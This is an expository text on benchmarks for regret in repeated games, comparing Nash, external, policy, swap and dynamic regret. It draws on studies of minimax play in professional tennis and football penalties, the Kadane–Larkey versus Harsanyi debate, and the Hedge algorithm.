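A regret benchmark should be a payoff that a well-informed player could reach. Suppose a row player knows the payoff matrix $A$ and the opponent's mixture $q$, and plays a best response for $T$ rounds. The player's expected payoff is $T \max_p p^\top A q$, which equals $Tv$ if $q$ is optimal. Nash regret against an optimal opponent is therefore the learner's shortfall from a player who knows $A$ and $q$ from the start but not the opponent's draws.

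In a simpler learning problem, where a gambler chooses between slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, regret is what the best machine would have paid on average, minus what the gambler won. Kosoy defines regret for a game similarly, as the total the learner could have obtained had it known the payoffs, minus the total it did obtain. Kosoy also assumes that the opponent knows the learner's rule and the payoffs and responds optimally. Regret then cannot be negative, because the opponent could play an equilibrium strategy in every round, and no learner could average more than $v$ against it.

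If the opponent plays a faulty mixture $q$ every round, an informed player would earn more than $v$, and Nash regret leaves out the difference. External regret includes it:

$$R^E_T - R^N_T = T\Big(\max_p \, p^\top A q - v\Big) = T\,W(q) .$$

This explains why, in the table comparing three learners over 100 rounds of G, each learner's external regret exceeded its Nash regret by exactly 25. The opponent played column 1 a quarter of the time, and knowing that mixture is worth 0.25 a round. In practice, how much the choice of baseline matters depends on how exploitable real opponents are.

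### Tennis serves

Professional sport offers a way to test whether people play equilibrium strategies. If both players in a zero-sum game do, every action a player uses must earn the same average payoff, and each player's choices must show no pattern over time.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested both predictions on tennis serves. A first serve nearly always goes towards one side of the service box or the other, and the receiver has to lean one way before seeing which. Walker and Wooders treated each point as a 2×2 game whose payoff is the probability that the server wins the point. They made up the payoffs below to resemble their data.

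| Probability that the server wins the point | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve to the right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The value of this game to the server is 0.65. The server should serve left a little over half the time, and the receiver should lean left two thirds of the time. A receiver who always knew where the serve was going would hold the server to at most 0.58, and a server who always knew which way the receiver would lean would win at least 0.73.

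Nobody can observe a receiver's lean or the four true probabilities, but a recording shows where each serve went and who won the point, which is enough for a test. If the receiver leans in the right proportions, serves to the left and to the right win equally often. Otherwise one side wins more often, and a server who knew the receiver's habits could profit. Unequal win rates are therefore evidence of a fault in the receiver's play, while a pattern in the directions of the serves would be a fault in the server's.

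Walker and Wooders used ten long tennis matches between top male players, played between 1974 and 1997. They separated the points by server and by side of the court, since the payoffs may differ, which gave 40 point games with 3,026 serves in total. They also had to assume that players treat each point as if it were the only one. Their earlier work had shown that equilibrium requires this in a match where each point has only two outcomes.

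"Minimax Play at Wimbledon" rejected equal win rates for left and right serves at the 5% level in one of the 40 point games, where chance alone would produce about two rejections. Across all 40, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed 85% of the time. However, players switched between left and right too often to be choosing at random, and a pattern that strong would arise by chance with probability of about 0.001.

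Laboratory subjects did far worse on the same tests. In an experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of subjects played a four-card game 105 times, for a nickel a win. In equilibrium, each player plays the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. Walker and Wooders rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 subjects, and the overall probability of such results by chance was about one in $10^{14}$. O'Neill's subjects also switched between the joker and the other cards too often. Walker and Wooders suggest that a game with simple rules can still take years to play well.

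Failing to find a difference is weak evidence if the test could easily have missed one, so Walker and Wooders used simulations to check how often their test would detect one. If every receiver in the made-up game leaned left half the time instead of two thirds, serves to the left would win 0.685 of the time and serves to the right 0.610. A server who knew this could earn 0.035 more than the value on each point, but the test would detect the fault only 58% of the time. If the receivers leaned left 40% of the time, the knowledge would be worth 0.056 a point and the test would detect the fault 98% of the time. The tennis result is therefore strong evidence against large faults that all receivers share, but much weaker evidence against faults worth three or four points in every hundred.

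A single point game is even weaker evidence. From one side of the court at Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall served 70 times to the left and 5 times to the right, and five serves are too few to estimate a win rate with any precision. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) reports that the win rates for left and right serves differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games, but only two of those differences were statistically significant.

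Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007), in a comment also titled *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, repeated the tests on 27 matches, which included women's and juniors' matches as well as men's. They could not reject equal win rates for the women, the juniors or all the matches together. The men's matches gave the lowest p-value, 0.067. In one case, though, Boris Becker won 29 of 32 points when he served left and 16 of 31 when he served right, playing Ivan Lendl from one side of the court at Wimbledon in 1989. Unlike Walker and Wooders, Hsu, Huang and Tang found little sign of a pattern in the serves. The two studies shared some matches, but both teams classified serves by eye and did not always agree. For John McEnroe's serves from the left-hand side of the court in the 1980 Wimbledon final, one team counted 85 and the other 75.

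An earlier working paper on this type of data, *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, instead calls the evidence for equilibrium mixed and argues that the test of equal win rates may lack power. It reports that simple rules that use little information do better than the minimax hypothesis for many top players.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) settled some of this in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* with a much larger dataset of nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. They included every match that Hawk-Eye covered, which answered the economist Colin Camerer's objection that Walker and Wooders, by choosing long matches, might have favoured matches in which both players were close to equilibrium. They also showed that, with so many matches, the older test rejects equal win rates too often even when they hold.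 Their replacement test includes a random step, so its result varies slightly each time, and they report how often it rejects at the 5% level.

The test never rejected equal win rates for men's first serves. It rejected them in about 45% of runs for women's first serves and 16% for their second serves, which is some, though not strong, evidence that the win rates were unequal. The rejections came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half. When a higher-ranked woman was receiving, serves in both directions won about equally often. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more reason to equalize the win rates, since male servers win 64% of points and female servers 58%, and a poor receiver in the men's game may lose more by leaning predictably to one side. This explanation fits the figures, but they did not test it directly.

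They also ran the new test on the matches collected by Hsu and colleagues. It never rejected the null hypothesis for the men, the group that had looked least consistent with equilibrium, but it did in 18% of runs for the women and 49% for the juniors. These results deserve little weight because they come from a few dozen matches and change this much with the choice of test.

In the large collection, as in Walker and Wooders, both men's and women's serves depended on earlier serves. The pattern was stronger for women than for men, and weaker among higher-ranked men than lower-ranked men. It need not be a mistake. If a receiver returns a serve better after just seeing one to the same place, the payoffs change from point to point, and a perfect server would switch sides more often than if each serve were chosen independently.

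### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is a similar contest, since the goalkeeper usually has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. It is hard to get enough data on any one pair of players because a kicker takes few penalties and seldom meets the same goalkeeper twice.

In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose tested predictions that hold even when the data mix many different pairs of kickers and goalkeepers. According to Gauriot and colleagues, they collected all 459 penalties taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years and allowed each player to choose left, centre or right. The kicks agreed with the theory's broad predictions, such as that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. They also found weak evidence against equal success rates across directions. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks,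 they rejected equality at the 10% level for 5, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) had a larger sample of 1,417 penalty kicks over five years, and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. He grouped kicks to the centre with kicks to the player's natural side. He rejected equal success rates on the two sides at the 5% level for only 2 of the 22 kickers, about one more than expected by chance.

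Gauriot and colleagues object that this analysis ignores changes of goalkeeper. Suppose, as an invented example, that a kicker scores 80% of the time against a weak goalkeeper and 70% against a strong one, on either side, so that knowing the goalkeepers' habits would not help. If the kicker takes 100 penalties against each, and goes left 70 times against the weak goalkeeper and 30 times against the strong one, the combined success rate is 77% on the left and 73% on the right. The two sides look unequal even though they are equal against each goalkeeper. With other numbers, combining the data could hide a real inequality instead.

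Researchers also dispute whether the skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that even the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium.

### Pressure points and longer plans

Two studies from 2025 question whether even the best tennis players serve so that an opponent would gain nothing by learning their strategy. *Minimax Under Pressure* examines the ten men with the most aces per match among the leading players of 2010 to 2015. It sorts serves by direction (wide, at the body or down the middle) and separates pressure points, such as break points and tie-breaks, from ordinary ones. If the players were following the equilibrium of a single point, every direction would win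 equally often and the share of serves in each direction would not depend on pressure. The data reject that combined hypothesis at the 99% level. Most of the ten players used their more successful serves more often on pressure points. When the same tests ignored pressure, the evidence against equilibrium mostly disappeared.

A vivid example comes from the 1980 Wimbledon final. From the left-hand side of the court, McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time when the score was 30–40. In the fourth-set tie-break he served to the backhand almost every time, and by the end Borg was moving across before McEnroe had served. Borg had found out McEnroe's strategy, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, although the proportions over the whole match looked well mixed.

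The paper accepts that a server may be right to save a good serve for the most important points if receivers get used to it, as John Isner may have done with his wide serve. That plan would be sound for the whole match but would still fail a test that looks at each point separately. The study also combines matches against different opponents. Although it selects similar opponents, stronger returners probably force more pressure points, so part of the difference between pressure and ordinary points may come from the opponents.

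Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, estimated more directly how much better serving would help. They considered plans for a whole service game, with serves to the left, to the right or at the body, and rejected the prediction that every plan has the same chance of winning it. They then calculated each server's best response by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game to find the best serve at every score. For most elite servers, the calculated plan would win significantly more often than their actual serving if receivers kept behaving as they do now, but receivers as attentive as Borg might soon adjust.

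## Choosing between the value and the best strategy in hindsight

If tennis receivers keep leaning as they do now, it is fair to compare a server's results with those of the best reply to those receivers. If they adjust as Borg did, it is fairer to compare the server's win rate with the value of the game. For a learner playing $T$ rounds, external regret uses the best reply as the benchmark and Nash regret uses the value. A simple inequality relates the two.

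### Why Nash regret never exceeds external regret

Let $p^*$ be an equilibrium strategy of the learner. It earns at least $v$ against whatever mixture $q_t$ the opponent plays in round $t$, so adding up the rounds gives

$$T v \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{*\top} A q_t \;\le\; \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^\top A q_t .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $p^*$ is one of the strategies over which the maximum is taken. Subtracting the learner's total payoff from both ends and averaging over the random draws gives $R^N_T \le R^E_T$.

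The gap between them depends only on the opponent's average mixture, $\bar q = (q_1 + \dots + q_T)/T$. A fixed strategy $p$ earns $T\,p^\top A \bar q$ in total, so

$$R^E_T - R^N_T = T\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,W(\bar q)\,\big],$$

where $W$ is the worth of knowing a mixture. The earlier formula covered only an opponent that never changes, and this one covers any opponent.

Suppose the opponent in G plays (0.8, 0.2) for 1,000 rounds. Playing row 1 throughout would earn 650. A learner that plays row 1 in about 71% of rounds expects to earn 520, so its Nash regret is 500 − 520 = −20 and its external regret is 650 − 520 = 130. The two regrets differ by 150 because a player who knows the opponent's mixture can earn 0.15 a round more than the value.

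A no-regret algorithm therefore earns at least the value per round in the long run, because its external regret per round shrinks to zero and its Nash regret cannot exceed its external regret. However, low Nash regret does not guarantee low external regret. The equilibrium strategy never has positive Nash regret, but its external regret in this example is 150, and would be 1,500 over 10,000 rounds.

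Low external regret is also harder to achieve. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any 2×2 game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, some opponent can make any learner's external regret grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$, even if the learner knows the payoffs exactly. In G, the opponent can do this by tossing a coin each round to choose its column. Every learner then expects exactly 0.5 a round, so its Nash regret is zero. But the coin rarely falls exactly evenly, so one row usually looks better afterwards. Over 1,000 rounds, the better row earns about 9.5 points more than 500 on average, and this excess counts as external regret even though no learner could have earned it through skill.

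### A fixed baseline

In a slot-machine problem, the learner can aim for the best machine because nothing stops it from playing that machine. In a game, the opponent can keep the learner away from part of the payoff table. The largest payoff in G is 1, but the row player never receives it if the opponent avoids column 2. Maiti and colleagues therefore replace the best entry with the equilibrium value. A lower baseline is the most that the learner can guarantee without mixing, which is 0.25 in G.

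The value depends only on the game's payoffs, so Nash regret always ranks learners by how much they earned. External regret may rank them differently, because its baseline depends on what the opponent did, and the opponent may have been responding to the learner. Suppose an opponent in G plays (1/2, 1/2) from the second round on if the learner opens with row 2, and (0.8, 0.2) if the learner opens with row 1. Leaving aside the opening round, two learners might finish 1,000 rounds as follows.

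| Learner | Earned | Nash regret | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with row 2, then plays anything | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens with row 1, then plays row 1 in 7 rounds out of 9 | 550 | −50 | 100 |

By external regret, the learner that earned less did better.

Maiti and colleagues show that in rock-paper-scissors, for any learner with low external regret, some opponent can make that regret grow like $\sqrt T$, about as fast as any opponent can against a good algorithm. In doing so, the opponent loses an amount proportional to $T$. They compare the players to two firms that would split a market evenly in equilibrium. The firm that tries to maximise its rival's external regret ends up with a quarter of the market.

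This can happen, for example, when the opponent plays rock with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, independently each round. Rock and paper then both earn the learner an average of 1/3 of a point per round, while scissors loses on average. The learner cannot predict which of rock and paper will do better, so over 1,000 rounds it can expect about 333 points, while the better of the two earns about 18 more on average.

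| Opponent over 1,000 rounds | Most the learner can expect to earn | External regret when it earns that |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 333 | about 18 |
| Each action 1/3 | 0 | about 27 |

External regret is nearly the same whether the opponent gives points away or plays perfectly, while Nash regret is −333 against the first opponent and 0 against the second. An opponent can cause external regret of the highest order while losing badly, but the table also shows that it does not have to lose to do so, since the perfect opponent causes slightly more external regret than the careless one.

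Maiti and colleagues conclude that Nash regret is the more representative measure for two players who care only about their own winnings. This is convincing when the opponent has the same goal, but many opponents are not very good.

### The case for exploiting weak opponents

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Over 1,000 games, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average, so its Nash regret is zero, even though playing paper throughout would have earned 500. A learner that noticed each habit quickly could have earned nearly 1,000.

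Liu and colleagues argue that a good strategy should earn at least the value and should also profit from opponents who play badly. They therefore measure a learner against the best fixed policy in hindsight from some chosen set, which in a single payoff table is external regret. If the set contains an equilibrium strategy, a low score on this measure guarantees a Nash regret at least as low. It also uses only the learner's own payoffs, so it still makes sense in games that are not zero-sum. (In games that move between states, this standard can be far harder to meet than the value.)

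In a single payoff table, the stronger standard is only modestly harder to meet. Hedge is a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards the actions that have earned the most so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner sees what each of its $n$ actions would have earned, a well-tuned Hedge has an external regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln n / 2}$. For 1,000 rounds of G, this bound is about 19 points.

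| 1,000 rounds of G | Equilibrium strategy | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Against (0.8, 0.2) | 500 | at least 631 |
| Against the worst possible opponent | 500 | at least 481 |

If the only possibilities are the worst case and an opponent like (0.8, 0.2), a designer should prefer Hedge even if the chance of meeting that opponent is only one in five. This comparison assumes the learner knows the payoffs well enough to compute the equilibrium strategy. Without that knowledge, it cannot rely on earning exactly 500 either.

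External regret does not measure everything a learner could gain from a weak opponent. Against the opponent that plays rock and then paper, its baseline is 500, the payoff from playing paper throughout. A learner that earned 600 would have an external regret of −100 despite missing almost 400 points. Dynamic regret is more demanding because its baseline is the payoff from the best action in each round. No learner can keep it low against an opponent that changes unpredictably, because the baseline assumes a correct guess in every round.

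### Counting the opponent's reactions

External regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, but an opponent that responds to the learner would have moved differently against another strategy. Policy regret takes this into account. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the opponent by a rule $f_t$ that turns the learner's strategies up to round $t$ into the opponent's strategy for that round. For a single payoff table, their definition becomes

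$$R^{P}_T = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^\top A\, f_t(p, \dots, p) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^\top A\, f_t(p_1, \dots, p_t) .$$

The left-hand sum is what the learner would have earned by playing $p$ from the start, with the opponent reacting to $p$ all along. External regret would use $f_t(p_1, \dots, p_{t-1}, p)$ in that sum instead, so the opponent would still be reacting to the strategies the learner actually played in earlier rounds.

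A learner in G plays row 1 for 1,000 rounds against each of two opponents. One sees the learner's current strategy and plays the most damaging reply. The other copies the learner, playing column 1 after row 1 and column 2 after row 2. The figures exclude the opening round.

| Opponent | Learner earns | Nash regret | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the most damaging reply | 250 | 250 | 750 | 250 |
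| Copies the learner's last row | 750 | −250 | 0 | 250 |

The opponent that plays the most damaging reply chooses column 2 in every round, so external regret compares the learner with row 2, which would have earned 1,000 against those choices. But if the learner had switched to row 2, the opponent would have played column 1 and the learner would have earned nothing. The most that any fixed strategy can earn against this opponent is $\max_p \min_q p^\top A q$ a round, which is the value of the game. Policy regret and Nash regret are therefore the same against this opponent, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that this also holds in games with states.

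Playing row 2 throughout would have earned 1,000 against the copying opponent, who would have moved to column 2. Row 1 still looks ideal because it is the best reply to column 1. Only policy regret counts the 250 points that the learner missed.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner may face either of two opponents in G, both with long memories. The first plays (0.8, 0.2) forever if the learner opens with row 1, and (1/2, 1/2) forever otherwise. The second plays (0.2, 0.8) forever if the learner opens with row 2, and (1/2, 1/2) forever otherwise. However the learner picks its opening row, it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong one against one of these opponents. It then earns 0.5 a round when it could have had at least 0.65, so its expected loss is at least 75 points over 1,000 rounds and 750 over 10,000. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove a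 general result of this kind, and obtain good guarantees only when the opponent has a short memory, always reacts in the same way and reacts similarly to similar strategies. Using the value as the benchmark requires no such assumptions, which is a strong argument for it when little is known about how the opponent reacts.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In the early 1980s, decision theorists had a related dispute about how a player should choose a strategy, rather than how to score it afterwards.

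The statistician Joseph Kadane and the political scientist Patrick Larkey held that probabilities express a person's own beliefs. As Levi summarises their case in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997), a player should estimate how likely each of the opponent's moves is and then maximise its expected payoff. No principle of rationality requires the player to believe that the opponent is rational. Whether the opponent is rational is a matter of fact, which the player should judge from whatever evidence it has. Two players who both follow this advice need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

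Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, add that on this view it matters much less whether a game is zero-sum, and more whether it is played once or repeatedly. A player in G who thinks the opponent will choose column 1 with probability 0.6 should play row 1, without considering the value of the game, because by that estimate row 1 has an expected payoff of 0.55 and row 2 has 0.4.

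Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that even when players do not expect each other to be completely rational, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations about one another. Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, returned to the difference between describing how people play and prescribing how they should.

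Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, criticised the standard reasoning even for two-player zero-sum games, where it looks safest. A common argument for equilibrium play is that a public theory of rational play must recommend an equilibrium, since otherwise a player who knew the theory would have a reason to deviate. Spohn accepts that if a theory recommends exactly one choice, that choice must be an equilibrium strategy, but nothing guarantees that the theory can narrow the choice to one. He also objects to adopting the maximin rule for zero-sum games without a more basic principle that explains where it applies, since most people agree that the rule gives absurd advice elsewhere.

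Harsanyi's information also does not give the row player a reason to play its equilibrium strategy. Even if the row player is certain that the opponent will play its own equilibrium strategy, (1/2, 1/2), every row strategy in G does equally well against it.

The blog post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* makes the stronger assumption that the opponent will have accurate beliefs about whatever strategy the player adopts and will act on them. A player who believes this expects $\min_q p^\top A q$ from each strategy $p$, so maximising expected payoff means choosing the maximin strategy. Kadane and Larkey's rule then gives the same strategy as von Neumann's. If the player otherwise expects (1/2, 1/2), even a small chance of such an opponent can be enough, as in the earlier example of a 10% chance of discovery.

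The hard part of Kadane and Larkey's advice is forming a belief about the opponent's play. *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2011) quotes an objection by the game theorist Roger Myerson. A player who tries to predict the opponent by imagining being in the opponent's place finds that the opponent is trying to predict the player. Myerson concludes that the player has to solve both players' problems together, as game theory does.

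Adversarial risk analysis, a later development of Kadane and Larkey's approach, tries to avoid circular reasoning by estimating how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes an analyst who puts probabilities on the opponent's aims, abilities and way of reasoning, then solves the opponent's problem under each possibility to get a distribution over the opponent's actions. Wang relies on evidence that people usually look only one or two steps ahead.

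In G, an opponent that does no strategic thinking about the learner might assume that it picks rows at random, and so choose column 1. The learner's best response is row 1. An opponent who expects that response will choose column 2, to which the best response is row 2, and an opponent who expects row 2 will return to column 1. The correct row changes with each step, so a learner that misjudges the opponent by one step earns 0.25 or 0 instead of 1 or 0.75. Putting probabilities on the number of steps reduces this problem, but the quality of the learner's choice then depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

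Harsanyi's assumption can also be tested against evidence, and it fits professional tennis players much better than O'Neill's laboratory subjects. This supports Kadane and Larkey on the narrow point that an opponent's rationality is an empirical question, but it does not show that acting on an estimate is safe. Suppose a learner in G observes the opponent playing (0.8, 0.2) and plays row 1 every time, and after 100 rounds the opponent notices and switches permanently to column 2. If the learner never revises its belief, it earns 65 + 225 = 290 over 1,000 rounds, while the equilibrium strategy would have earned 500.

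Rothe takes a position between the two sides. A player who knows only that its opponent is not rational has no sound basis for assigning exact probabilities. If the player dislikes that uncertainty, cautious, maximin-style play can be reasonable. The value can therefore be a sensible target against both an excellent opponent and one about whom the player knows almost nothing.

The dispute matters somewhat less in repeated play. External regret is measured against the payoff of the best reply to $\bar q$, which Kadane and Larkey's player would earn if its belief matched the opponent's average play exactly. A no-regret algorithm gets close to that payoff without any starting belief, and still earns nearly the value if the opponent plays as well as Harsanyi expects.

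### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the most the learner can guarantee is also the most a good opponent will allow, because the opponent gains whatever the learner loses. In other games, the opponent may have no reason to keep the learner's payoff low. In Nash's matching game, each player gains 1 if their actions match and loses 10 if they don't, and the most the learner can guarantee is −4.5, by choosing evenly between the two actions. A learner that averaged −4 would beat this baseline by half a point a round, even though both players could have had 1 every round. Equilibrium payoffs do not provide a single baseline either, since the game has two equilibria worth 1 to each player and a mixed one worth −4.5.

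Policy regret works better for this game if the opponent always chooses its own best reply to the learner's current strategy. The baseline is then the Stackelberg payoff, which is the most the learner can earn by committing to a strategy that the opponent can see. Here it is 1 a round, because the opponent will match any action it sees the learner commit to.

External regret is still well defined, but it protects the learner less than it does in a zero-sum game. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and plans against it over the whole match. In some games, this opponent can profit by playing one strategy for the first half and another for the second, often at the learner's expense. They cite earlier work in which an auctioneer designs a changing auction that takes all of a bidder's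 gain, even though the bidder uses a standard no-regret algorithm. This cannot happen on a large scale in a zero-sum game, because the inequality between the regrets keeps the learner's average payoff close to the value or above it.

Swap regret offers more protection. It compares the learner's payoff with what it could have earned by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it occurred. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if an algorithm has low swap regret, no other algorithm does at least as well against every type of opponent and much better against some. Several popular no-regret algorithms lack this property in some games. But low swap regret is not necessary for this property, and in some contract problems both sides do better if the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate.

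### Games with more than two players

A zero-sum game with three or more players may have no single value. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a voting game that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for a similar purpose. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1.

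Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A learner that follows one equilibrium loses 1 every round if the other two players have settled on the other equilibrium. If the learner mixes evenly, it still loses an average of 1/2 a round to two opponents who always agree, and −1/2 is the most it can guarantee. If it knew what the two opponents were going to do, it could join them and lose nothing. With two players, by the minimax theorem, knowing the opponent's mixture is worth nothing when the opponent plays optimally, but here that knowledge is worth 1/2 a round.

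Ge and colleagues propose a different target for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Each player should get at least an equal share of the total payoff, which is 0 in a zero-sum game. They prove that in some games, opponents with fixed but different strategies can keep the learner below 0 whatever it does. In others, opponents who all play the same strategy can do so if they can change it at will in response to the learner. An equal share is achievable if the opponents share a strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to find out what it is. By symmetry, a learner that copies the common strategy is in the same position as everyone else, so its expected payoff is 0.

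Large gaming sites can come close to meeting these conditions. A player who joins random tables there in effect faces the average strategy of the whole pool. For a table of $n$ players drawn from a pool of $N$, with payoffs between −1 and 1, Ge and colleagues show that the error in this approximation is at most $2(n-2)^2/N$. At a six-player table with a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0032 a round. One player is also unlikely to change the average strategy of a large pool quickly.

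If the pool does not change, external regret is a good guide, because some action always earns at least 0 and a no-regret algorithm comes close to the best action. If the pool changes, external regret can be misleading. Suppose the two opponents in the voting game both choose 0 for 100 rounds, then both choose 1 for 100, and so on for 1,000 rounds. Either action, played every round, would have lost 500, so a learner that lost 500 has an external regret of zero. A learner that repeats what an opponent did in the previous round loses 1 at each of the nine switches, and perhaps 1 more in the first round. Ge and colleagues prove that such copying never loses much more than the total amount by which the opponents' play changes. To beat a slowly changing pool and not just break even, they recommend using an algorithm with low dynamic regret.

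Ge and colleagues also tested self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can lead towards an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against any opponent. In the voting game, the opponents chose one action 49% of the time and the other 51%. Hedge settled on the more popular action in all 100 runs and earned about 0.01 a round. The versions of self-play settled on the less popular action in 42% to 52% of runs, and lost about 0.01 a round when they did. In a 30-player game designed as a trap, self-play lost 12.67 a round while Hedge won 1. The experiments show that self-play's success in games with more than two players depends on the game and the opponents, not that it usually fails. A program trained by self-play reached a superhuman standard at six-player poker.

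### Matching the benchmark to the situation

| Situation | Suitable benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game; the opponent may be excellent, or may discover the learner's strategy | The value (Nash regret) |
| Two-player zero-sum game; the opponent has habits and pays little attention to the learner | The best single strategy in hindsight (external regret) |
| The opponent reacts to the learner in a regular way and has a short memory | The best strategy with reactions counted (policy regret) |
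| A single meeting with an opponent about whom there is good evidence | The best reply to a considered forecast |
| Not zero-sum; the opponent may plan against the learning algorithm | The best replacement for each action (swap regret) |
| Symmetric game with many players drawn from a large, stable pool | An equal share, which low external regret secures |
| The same, with a pool that changes slowly | An equal share, which low dynamic regret secures |

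## Learning to earn the value when the payoffs are unknown

A learner that does not know the payoff table cannot compute an equilibrium strategy in advance, but it can still learn to earn about the value of the game. How quickly it does so depends mainly on what it sees after each round. The easiest case is full feedback, where the learner sees what each of its rows would have earned. Hedge, the algorithm compared with the equilibrium strategy in the previous section, is designed for this case.

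### How Hedge learns

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who divides his stake among friends who bet on horse races. He wants to win nearly as much as if he had bet everything with the luckiest friend, so he gives more money to the friends who have done best so far. In a game, the rows take the place of the friends.

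Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and count a row's loss in a round as 1 minus its payoff. Hedge starts every row with a weight of 1 and plays each row with probability proportional to its weight. After the opponent plays $q_t$, it updates the weight of each row $i$:

$$w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,\beta^{\,1-(Aq_t)_i}, \qquad p_t(i) = \frac{w_t(i)}{\sum_k w_t(k)} .$$

The number $\beta$ is a little below 1 and sets how fast the learner reacts. For 10,000 rounds of G, a suitable choice is 0.988. If the opponent opens with column 2, row 1 earns 0.25 and row 2 earns 1. Row 1's weight drops to 0.991 and row 2's stays at 1, so the learner next plays row 1 with probability 0.498 instead of 0.5.

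The proof that Hedge has low external regret follows the total weight $W$. Let $L$ be the learner's expected total loss and $L_i$ the loss from playing row $i$ throughout. The total weight cannot fall below the weight of any single row, which ends at $\beta^{L_i}$. On the other hand, the learner loses heavily only when the rows with most of the weight lose heavily, and then $W$ falls fast. Since $\beta^x \le 1-(1-\beta)x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, each round multiplies $W$ by at most 1 minus $(1-\beta)$ times the learner's loss in that round. With $n$ rows, this gives

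$$\beta^{L_i} \le W \le n\,e^{-(1-\beta)L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \le \frac{L_i \ln(1/\beta) + \ln n}{1-\beta} .$$

When $\beta$ is close to 1, the $L_i$ term is nearly equal to $L_i$, but the $\ln n$ term is large. Setting $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln n/T})$ balances the two terms and gives an external regret of at most $\sqrt{2T\ln n} + \ln n$.

For 10,000 rounds of G, this bound is 118 points. Since Nash regret never exceeds external regret, Hedge earns at least 4,882 points, or 0.488 a round. The sharper bound from the previous section, $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$, halves the possible shortfall to 59 points. Freund and Schapire point out that the learner needs to know nothing about the game, even if the opponent knows both the payoffs and the algorithm.

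### A second proof of the minimax theorem

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use Hedge to prove von Neumann's theorem. They let Hedge play against an opponent that always chooses the most damaging reply to the learner's current mixture. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the two players' mixtures over $T$ rounds, and let $\Delta_T = \sqrt{2\ln n/T} + \ln n/T$ be the bound on Hedge's regret per round. Written in payoffs, their argument is

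$$\min_q\max_p p^\top A q \;\le\; \max_p p^\top A\bar q \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p_t^\top A q_t + \Delta_T \;\le\; \min_q \bar p^\top A q + \Delta_T \;\le\; \max_p\min_q p^\top A q + \Delta_T .$$

The second inequality is Hedge's regret bound. The third holds because the opponent's reply in each round was at least as damaging as any fixed $q$ would have been. The min-max therefore exceeds the max-min by at most $\Delta_T$. Since $\Delta_T$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, the two must be equal.

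The same inequalities show that Hedge approximately solves a game. The average mixture $\bar p$ guarantees the row player at least $v - \Delta_T$, and $\bar q$ limits the row player to at most $v + \Delta_T$. After 10,000 rounds of G, both guarantees are within 0.012 of the value. The opponent can always choose a single column as a best reply, so $\bar q$ uses at most $T$ columns even if the table has billions. The guarantee applies to the average mixture, and Hedge's mixture in the last round may be worse.

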